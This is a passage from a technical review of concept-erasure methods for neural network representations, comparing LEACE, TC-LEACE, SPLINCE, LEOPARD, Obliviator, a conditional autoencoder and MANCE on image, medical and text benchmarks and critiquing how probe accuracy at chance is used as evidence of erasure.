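LEACE gives both groups an average of zero by shifting each group in the direction opposite to its association with the task. Among people with task label +1, this leaves one group at 0.4 and the other at 1.6, so anyone who knows the label can tell the group from the value.

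The shift also makes the task harder. Before the edit, the two task labels were 2 units apart in the first coordinate. After it, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are only 0.8 apart, while (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are 3.2 apart. The points in He and colleagues' figure are spread out, so the task labels overlap, but only where the two closer clusters meet. Those two clusters also contain most of the people, because most people follow the usual association.

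The vector in the last column avoids both problems but loses overall guardedness. It depends only on the task label, so the group can be predicted from it exactly as well as from the label.

The conflict also applies to nonlinear readers. He et al. prove that if h is fully independent of Z but still informative about y, and y and Z are associated, then h must reveal something about Z to anyone who knows y.

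### Why a probe at chance can be no evidence

A common check is to train a linear probe on the erased vectors and confirm that it performs at chance. The theorem already guarantees this result on the data used to fit LEACE, where a fully trained logistic regression gives every example the same probability and so has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

In the example above, this probe would score 0.5 on the LEACE column even though the four values identify every person's group. It would also score 0.5 if the vectors contained no information about the group. The check can therefore reveal a numerical error in the edit, but it cannot distinguish a safe representation from an unsafe one.

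He and colleagues compared this check with more demanding ones on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images in every combination. The vectors came from four general-purpose image networks: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. Except in the check on the fitting data, they used photographs of different people to fit the eraser, train the attackers and test them.

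| Test after LEACE | AUC for the hidden attribute, range across networks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the fitting data | 0.500 |
| Linear probe on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Probe with two hidden layers on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Attacker who knows the task label, scored within each label | 0.860–0.900 |

The last row uses whichever attacker, linear or nonlinear, did better on validation data. After LEACE, attackers kept 91.5–97.3% of the within-label margin above chance that they had on the original vectors.

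Most of that leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to remove, so the theorem about linear guardedness doesn't explain it. The linear part is much smaller. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached a within-label AUC of 0.579, or 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest association. The theorem predicts this increase with association.

The loss in task performance from LEACE also followed the geometry of the example. Between 76% and 80% of the linear task classifiers' loss in AUC came from comparisons between people in different groups. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the task labels are Δ standard deviations apart within each group, LEACE changes the separation between groups to (1 − β)Δ for pairs that follow a positive association and (1 + β)Δ for the reverse pairs. Using only measurements from before the edit, this model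 predicted the loss from between-group comparisons with an average error of about 0.003. The prediction is useful for deciding whether to apply LEACE, although the average loss from these comparisons was only 0.011–0.014. Nonlinear task classifiers lost almost no AUC.

### TC-LEACE and the chest X-rays

The edit in the last column of the example is *task-conditional LEACE*, or TC-LEACE. It starts from a decomposition of the covariance between h and the attribute:

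Cov(h, Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of people with y = 1. For each task label, c is the covariance between h and Z among people with that label, ρ is their share with Z = 1, and μ is their average vector. The last term comes from the association with the task.

LEACE makes the whole sum zero, so when the last term is nonzero, at least one of the first two must also be nonzero to cancel it. TC-LEACE removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last term alone. Like LEACE, it whitens the vectors and projects out the directions to be removed, but it may remove two directions instead of one. It needs both labels for every example during fitting but neither when the edit is applied.

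He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The table gives AUCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
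| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two standard checks here. The linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attacker that was not given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could distinguish those with a tube from those without one, with an AUC of 0.771.

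LEACE also made linear diagnosis worse. It made pneumothoraces with a chest tube harder to detect than those without one, reversing the original pattern. TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the lost AUC. It also did better than LEACE on images without tubes, so the gain did not come only from letting the classifier use the tube as a clue.

However, TC-LEACE did not reduce within-label leakage. The linear attacker did slightly better after it than after LEACE, probably because the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. In a later exploratory test, He and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same vectors it was meant to protect. The linear attacker then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This supports the theory, since sampling error in the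 eraser cannot explain the difference, but TC-LEACE removes little leakage compared with what a nonlinear attacker can find.

On CelebA, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the cross-group task loss for the most strongly associated third of pairs. It made almost no difference for the middle third and did slightly worse for the rest. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The X-ray result is more impressive, but it comes from one pair of labels at one hospital, and He and colleagues explored those data before fixing their hypotheses.

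Another method tries to hide the tube by using each image's chest-tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without one. It raised the nonlinear attacker's within-label AUC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical network. Part of the average difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it pushes apart patients who have the same diagnosis and makes the tube easier to detect.

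Whether TC-LEACE is preferable depends on why someone wants the attribute removed. A hospital that has already agreed to reveal the diagnosis gains little by hiding what the diagnosis implies about treatment. TC-LEACE is unsuitable for an employer who wants equal hiring rates for men and women, because by design it keeps group differences that follow from the task label.

### Preserving the task signal with SPLINCE

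Holstege and colleagues keep the requirement of overall guardedness but try to protect the task. Their method, SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), looks for a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

- P·Cov(h, Z) = 0, so the edited vectors have no covariance with the attribute.
- P·Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y), so their covariance with the task label stays the same.

SPLINCE is the projection that changes the vectors least while removing their covariance with the attribute and preserving their covariance with the task. These two conditions are compatible unless a direction that covaries with the attribute is also needed to preserve the covariance with the task. When the attribute and task labels are both binary, the conditions conflict only if the two covariance vectors are parallel.

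In the two-dimensional example, LEACE lowers the covariance between the first coordinate and the task label from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE restores it to 1 by stretching the same four positions:

| Task label, group | First coordinate after LEACE | First coordinate after SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| +1, −1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| −1, +1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| −1, −1 | −0.4 | −0.625 |

Each value has grown by the same factor, so a retrained linear classifier can make the same predictions from either column, and the groups remain just as distinguishable within each label. This agrees with the theorem that projections deleting the same directions are equivalent for linear classifiers retrained without regularisation. It also follows from He and colleagues' result that SPLINCE must leave within-label covariance whenever the task and the attribute are associated. On the X-rays, linear classifiers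 retrained after SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUC.

SPLINCE can still help when retraining penalises large weights, because the stretched task signal needs smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE on biographies and on toxic comments when the task and the attribute were strongly correlated. It also improved accuracy for the combination of task label and attribute with the lowest accuracy.

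The other use is in models whose later layers stay frozen. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama language models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" and not "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much the odds of "he" multiply when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect:

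| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept a stronger factual effect than LEACE in every model. But under SPLINCE, the factual effect grew by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance doesn't preserve how a frozen model uses the information. SPLINCE may also change the vectors more than LEACE does, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

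In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead change the vectors before erasure. They measure how much deleting one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to predict another, then train a transformation that reduces this overlap. Applying the transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy for the worst-served combination by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the erased concept. The transformation can reduce unnecessary damage to task performance, but it leaves each person's task label and attribute unchanged. If the two are associated, the conflict between overall and within-label guardedness also applies to the transformed vectors.

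## Erasure aimed at nonlinear probes

LEACE equalises the groups' average vectors, but an eraser that defeats every probe must make their whole distributions identical. Averages and covariances don't contain enough information to compute that edit, so nonlinear methods learn it by training.

### Linear erasure on nonlinear features

One approach is to apply a linear eraser to nonlinear features. A *kernel* is a function k(h, h′) that measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the inner product of φ(h) and φ(h′), where φ(h) is a list of features computed from h. The list may be infinitely long, but an algorithm that needs only inner products can use k without computing the list.

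In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues applied R-LACE's minimax game to the kernel features φ(h) instead of h, deleting directions in that feature space until linear predictors there failed. This kept some nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender. However, they found no single kernel whose features contained all the information about gender, and they concluded that protecting against all nonlinear adversaries at once is hard.

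Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why. Linear erasure in a feature space stops linear predictors that use those features, but another classifier can combine the remaining features nonlinearly. In the earlier example of the four quadrant vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in group A, and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are in group B. Suppose the features are h₁, h₂ and their product h₁h₂. The product is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, so a linear eraser deletes it, but a small network can still recover the group by multiplying h₁ and h₂.

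FaRM (2022) and its kernel version, KRaM (2023), both by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, train a network to spread out the vectors within each attribute group. They measure spread by the number of bits needed to encode the vectors to a fixed precision. If two members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups, a classifier has little information for predicting the attribute. But Akbari and colleagues report that a suitable classifier can still partly recover the attribute after FaRM.

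### LEOPARD: matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that erasure has to destroy information, while FaRM and KRaM learn functions that are invertible in principle. Their method, LEOPARD, deletes dimensions with an orthogonal projection, as INLP does, but chooses which ones to delete by comparing the groups' whole distributions.

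The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the distance between the groups' average feature vectors φ(h). Writing a and a′ for random members of one group and b and b′ for random members of the other,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

If φ(h) were h, this would be the squared distance between the group averages, which LEACE already makes zero. LEOPARD uses the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

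Suppose one group always has the value 0 and the other is split evenly between 1 and −1. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but with σ = 1, MMD² is 1 + 0.568 − 1.213, or about 0.355. If every value is divided by ten while σ stays at 1, MMD² falls to about 0.00007, although the groups are as easy to separate as before. A small MMD² can therefore mean either that the groups are alike or that σ is too large for the kernel to register their difference.

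LEOPARD writes the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimises

MMD² + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖²

by gradient descent. The second term keeps the columns of U close to perpendicular and of length 1. After training, the algorithm replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that the approximate matrix may erase the attribute better. But it may also have shrunk some directions without deleting them, as in the division by ten, and a probe could undo that by using larger weights.

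A projection can hide an attribute from nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. For the quadrant vectors, deleting the second coordinate leaves the values 1 and −1 in both groups, so no probe can tell the groups apart, and the first coordinate is unchanged. This works only if the groups match in some subspace that is large enough to be useful. The number of dimensions kept, r, determines the trade-off between hiding the attribute and preserving everything else, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no value of r is best for every purpose.

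A low MMD in training doesn't ensure equal averages either. A *cascaded* version therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, then LEOPARD to what remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger report state-of-the-art erasure on word vectors, biographies and tweets.

### Obliviator: reducing dependence in rounds

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a neural network to edit the vectors. It measures leakage with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which applies one kernel to the vectors and another to the attribute, then sums the squared covariances between every feature of the first kernel and every feature of the second. With kernels such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent. For an attribute with two values, HSIC is MMD² multiplied by a constant, so LEOPARD and Obliviator reduce essentially the same quantity with different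 kinds of edit.

HSIC can also be viewed as an adversarial game. The largest term in the sum comes from whichever smooth function of the vector covaries most with the attribute, and linear algebra finds that function directly. Since no adversary has to learn by gradient steps, none can lag behind the encoder. The measure's sensitivity still depends on the kernel and the number of examples.

Let h be the original vector, hᵢ the input to round i, and r the output of that round's encoder. Training minimises

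HSIC(r, Z) − τ₁ · HSIC(r, h) − τ₂ · HSIC(r, hᵢ) − τ₃ · HSIC(r, y)

The first term penalises dependence on the attribute, and the others reward dependence on the original vector h, the current vector hᵢ and the task label y. An unsupervised version leaves out y. Akbari and colleagues include h and hᵢ even when task labels are available, because some task information may be easier to detect through its relation to h than through its relation to y.

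They expect a single round of training to reach a poor solution because the goals conflict. Each round therefore includes another step that searches for functions of r that covary as strongly as possible with h, hᵢ and y while having zero covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions become the next round's input, which makes it easier for the next encoder to find and keep useful information unrelated to the attribute.

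### A conditional autoencoder and its theorem

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep HSIC as the penalty for leakage but argue against using it to measure the leakage that remains. Multiplying r by a small number lowers HSIC(r, h) without losing any information, so HSIC may reflect how the encoder arranges the vectors rather than how much information they contain.

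Their alternative is an autoencoder. An encoder turns h into a code r of 512 numbers. A decoder receives r and the true value of the attribute, and tries to reconstruct h. Training minimises

average ‖h − d(r, Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r, Z)

where d is the decoder. The decoder gets Z for free, as in the method of Moyer and colleagues, so storing Z in the code doesn't help with reconstruction. Both networks minimise the same loss, which avoids the cycling of adversarial training.

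The theorem assumes that each vector comes from two independent sources, the attribute Z and everything else, U. It also assumes that the pair (U, Z) determines h and that h determines the pair. Suppose the trained autoencoder then satisfies two conditions exactly:

- The decoder reconstructs h perfectly from r and Z.
- The code r is independent of Z.

Then r is *perfectly nonlinearly guarded*, which Simai and colleagues define as being independent of the attribute while containing as much information about h as any independent code could. The proof is short. Since r is computed from h, knowing Z as well as h tells us nothing more about r, and so

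I(h; r) = I(Z; r) + I(h; r | Z)

Independence makes the first term zero. The second term equals H(h | Z) − H(h | r, Z), and perfect reconstruction makes H(h | r, Z) zero. The code therefore contains H(h | Z) bits about h. No independent code can contain more, because H(h | r, Z) is never negative.

The theorem gives a target to aim for, but it assumes that r is independent of Z. Its new result is that, under this assumption, perfect reconstruction proves that the encoder has discarded only the attribute. Simai and colleagues also show that, if U can be recovered stably from h and Z, a small error in reconstructing h implies a small error in recovering U. They give no corresponding bound on leakage when independence holds only approximately.

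They state that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to reach either condition, and their results suggest that it had reached neither on biographies encoded by BERT. A probe's accuracy on gender fell from 60.4% after 200 passes through the data to 54.7% after 500, still slightly above the 53.7% from always guessing the majority gender.

The penalty also can't detect an attribute that affects only a code's length, because the algorithm scales every code to length 1 before computing HSIC. The scaling prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the codes, but it may leave such an attribute recoverable by a probe trained on the unscaled codes.

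### What perfect erasure must cost

The argument in the proof also shows that, for any eraser, edited vectors that are fully independent of the attribute contain at most H(h | Z) bits about the originals. The quadrant projection reaches this limit, since it keeps one bit and H(h | Z) is one bit.

Sometimes no fixed edit can reach this limit. Suppose each group has two possible vectors, split 50/50 in one group and 90/10 in the other. An edit that maps each vector to one new vector can make the groups' distributions equal only by mapping all four to the same point. That loses all the information in the vectors, even though H(h | Z) is about 0.73 bits if the groups are equally common. An edit with some randomness could do better. Simai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that U has the same distribution in both groups. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by Basu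 Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, studies these limits in general, including the conditions that the data and the edit must meet to reach them.

Similar reasoning limits how much a fully erased vector can contain about the task:

I(y; r) ≤ H(y | Z)

If y is a yes-or-no label that is positive for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, this allows 0.72 bits.

The limit is easier to interpret as accuracy. A classifier that sees only r must predict positive for the same share, s, of each group, so it misclassifies at least |0.8 − s| of one group and |s − 0.2| of the other. If the groups are equally common, the average error is at least 30%, so no task classifier can be more than 70% accurate. More generally, if their shares of positive labels differ by β, accuracy can be at most 1 − |β|/2.

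In earlier results on the most skewed tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%. If the test tweets were as skewed as the training tweets, accuracy after perfect erasure could have been at most 70%, so complete independence would have required most of that loss.

When the attribute and the task overlap only partly, the cost has to be measured. Because Obliviator works in rounds, it produces a curve of task accuracy against leakage. Akbari and colleagues conclude from these curves that erasure costs less on the better-separated representations of more capable models. Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator on Bias in Bios. The table shows how well probes could still predict profession at about the same accuracy on gender:

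| Model | Accuracy on gender after erasure | Profession, original | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

For BERT, Obliviator reached 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder used no profession labels. Compared with the autoencoder, FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD also either lost considerably more profession accuracy or left more gender information in BERT's vectors.

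The methods differ so much that much of what Obliviator sacrifices must be due to the method rather than the data. But the autoencoder's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Simai and colleagues developed the autoencoder method and ran the comparisons themselves. For each method, they also reported only the run with the best compromise out of five random starts.

The simulation illustrates why some loss of information is unavoidable. It generated data from three hidden quantities and made the attribute depend more and more on one of them. Probes for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The code kept the two unrelated quantities almost perfectly, but lost more of the third as the attribute's dependence on it grew.

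### MANCE: following a probe along the data

Another group of methods again uses a trained adversary. Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP; Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) adapts INLP to nonlinear classifiers. It trains a network to predict the attribute, moves each vector to the network's decision boundary, and repeats.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, argue that unrestricted moves of this kind do unnecessary damage. They assume that a model's vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface preserve other information better than edits that leave it. MANCE has 60 rounds, each with four steps:

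1. Train a network with 512 hidden units to predict the attribute, or reuse the last one. The algorithm trains a new network every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, find the nearest original, unedited vectors and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Take the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest, keep only the part that lies along those local directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
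4. Move the vector to reduce its component along the result, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

A version called MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most, because LEACE does not remove these differences.

The largest test covers 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Avitan and colleagues separately erased gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) from the middle layer of each model. For each attribute, they also tracked a *control*, something the edit should preserve, such as the profession in a biography. The table shows the results when the control's accuracy is allowed to fall by at most five points. Leakage is a fresh probe's average accuracy above the majority rate, and a setting counts as "at chance"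 if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of that rate.

| Method | Average leakage, points | Settings at chance, of those within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE, then deleting two directions of unequal spread | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
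| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

These figures come from the paper's main comparison. A separate table, on adding MANCE to earlier methods, lists Obliviator with 0.0 points of leakage and only 13 settings within the limit. The detailed results show Obliviator within the limit in more than 13 settings, which supports the main comparison. The separate table may include only the settings where Obliviator reached chance.

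LEACE and INLP do badly here because they weren't designed to stop nonlinear probes. Obliviator's leakage is mostly in gender, where it didn't bring the probe's accuracy down to chance on any of the 13 models within the five-point limit. This agrees with its trade-off curves, which show that it hides gender only when profession accuracy drops by much more than five points.

Avitan and colleagues attribute MANCE's advantage to using only local directions. They tested this by running MANCE++ without that restriction, which left 10.0 points of leakage. But the unrestricted version may also move vectors much farther, and that alone could explain the worse result. MANCE subtracts λ times a vector's component along the chosen direction, and it sets λ separately for each vector to limit how far the vector moves. The unrestricted version uses MANCE's average λ, 29.31, for every vector. If it applies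 λ in the same way, a vector whose component is 1 moves by more than 29, where MANCE might have limited the move to 0.5.

The choice of controls also matters. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes from the vectors that the image network CLIP produces for CelebA photographs. They used two sets of controls, the five other attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated. With a five-point limit and weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ hid the attribute "male" completely. With strongly correlated controls, it left the probe 37.3 points above chance, the same as LEACE.

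The accuracy limit explains why. Wearing lipstick has a correlation of about 0.80 with gender. If both attributes were evenly split, a probe could predict lipstick with at most 60% accuracy from vectors that hid gender completely. A probe can reach at least 90% on the original vectors, since one still beat the majority rate by 40 points after LEACE had been used to remove lipstick. Lipstick is one of five controls, so a 30-point fall lowers their average by six points, which is more than the test allows. No eraser could have passed without raising accuracy on the other controls.

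### Whether "at chance" means more than it did in 2018

The MANCE scores come from fresh probes, so they can't be explained by an adversary that lags behind the encoder. But they still depend on how strong the probes are.

The test probe has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps. The networks that guide MANCE's edits have 512 hidden units and train for 800 steps. The probe is therefore weaker than the adversary it is supposed to check, whereas in the 2018 experiment the two had the same architecture.

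One result shows directly that this probe misses information. On Gemma-3-12B, its accuracy on gender was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but rose to 60.6% after a further projection of the same vectors. A projection can't add information, and the rise is several times larger than sampling error on 2,400 test examples, so information about gender must have been present when the probe scored 53.9%.

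Sycophancy in Mistral-7B is a more extreme example. After LEACE and the deletion of two more directions, the probe scored exactly the majority rate, 55.1%. According to the paper, the unrestricted version of MANCE++ starts from those vectors and edits them using only a trained network. Yet its best result within the limit left the probe 36.7 points above chance. Unless the edit had access to the test labels, the earlier score badly understated how much information about sycophancy remained.

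A probe that gives the same answer for every input scores exactly the majority rate. For gender, the probe scored 53.9% after MANCE++ on 11 of the 13 models. That score alone doesn't show whether MANCE++ had removed the attribute or the probe had failed to learn.

Avitan and colleagues also selected the scores they report in a way that favours values near zero. MANCE produces a new set of vectors in every round, and among the rounds where the control stays within the limit, they report the one whose leakage on the test data is closest to chance. The standard error of each accuracy is about one point, so with 60 rounds to choose from, the leakage in one of them may be close to zero by luck. They apply the same rule to the other iterative methods, but LEACE produces only one result. Choosing the round on validation data would have avoided this problem.

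The half-point threshold for "at chance" is also narrower than the sampling error. On several models, Obliviator's probe for safety scored 0.7 or 0.8 points *below* the majority rate, and these count as failures in the table. The average leakage is therefore a fairer comparison than the number of settings at chance.

This doesn't explain the whole difference between MANCE++ and the older methods. With the same weak probe, leakage was almost 19 points after LEACE and almost zero after MANCE++, so MANCE++ does make the attributes harder to extract. Avitan and colleagues describe the scores as measurements with a fixed probe, not as guarantees, and they report no tests with larger probes or other kinds of classifier.

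Simai and colleagues tested their autoencoder harder. Their main probe has five hidden layers, and they train it three times on each representation and report the highest accuracy. They also attacked the erased BERT vectors with three other kinds of classifier:

| Probe | Biographies, gender | Mention tweets, race | Sentiment tweets, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
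| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention tweets, the network detected less than three points of leakage and the nearest-neighbour classifier more than seven. Simai and colleagues say their main conclusions don't depend on the type of probe, which is reasonable for the comparison between methods. But a researcher who had tried only the network would have missed most of the leakage, which was larger than the six points by which the 2018 probe beat chance on race in the sentiment task.

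Another example of a probe's limits comes from *steering*, the practice of editing a model's vectors to change its output. One edit meant to reduce toxic output matches the averages and covariances of the vectors for toxic and non-toxic text. Newly trained probes identified toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the edited vectors, and with 84.9% after the researchers applied the edit's inverse. An invertible map doesn't change how much information the vectors contain, so the difference comes entirely from how well the probes could use that information.

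Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a classifier. They computed HSIC between the codes and the race labels on held-out tweets, then recomputed it 500 times with the labels shuffled. If the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, they rejected independence. They did this on 20 separate samples of each size, where chance alone would produce about one rejection:

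| Data | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment | After erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased codes are much closer to being independent of race than the original vectors, with HSIC lower by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets, but they are not fully independent. The test did not detect dependence with 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 it rejected independence in at least half of the samples. This happened on the sentiment tweets even though every probe was within about one point of the majority rate. The theorem's condition therefore failed on both datasets where Simai and colleagues tested it.
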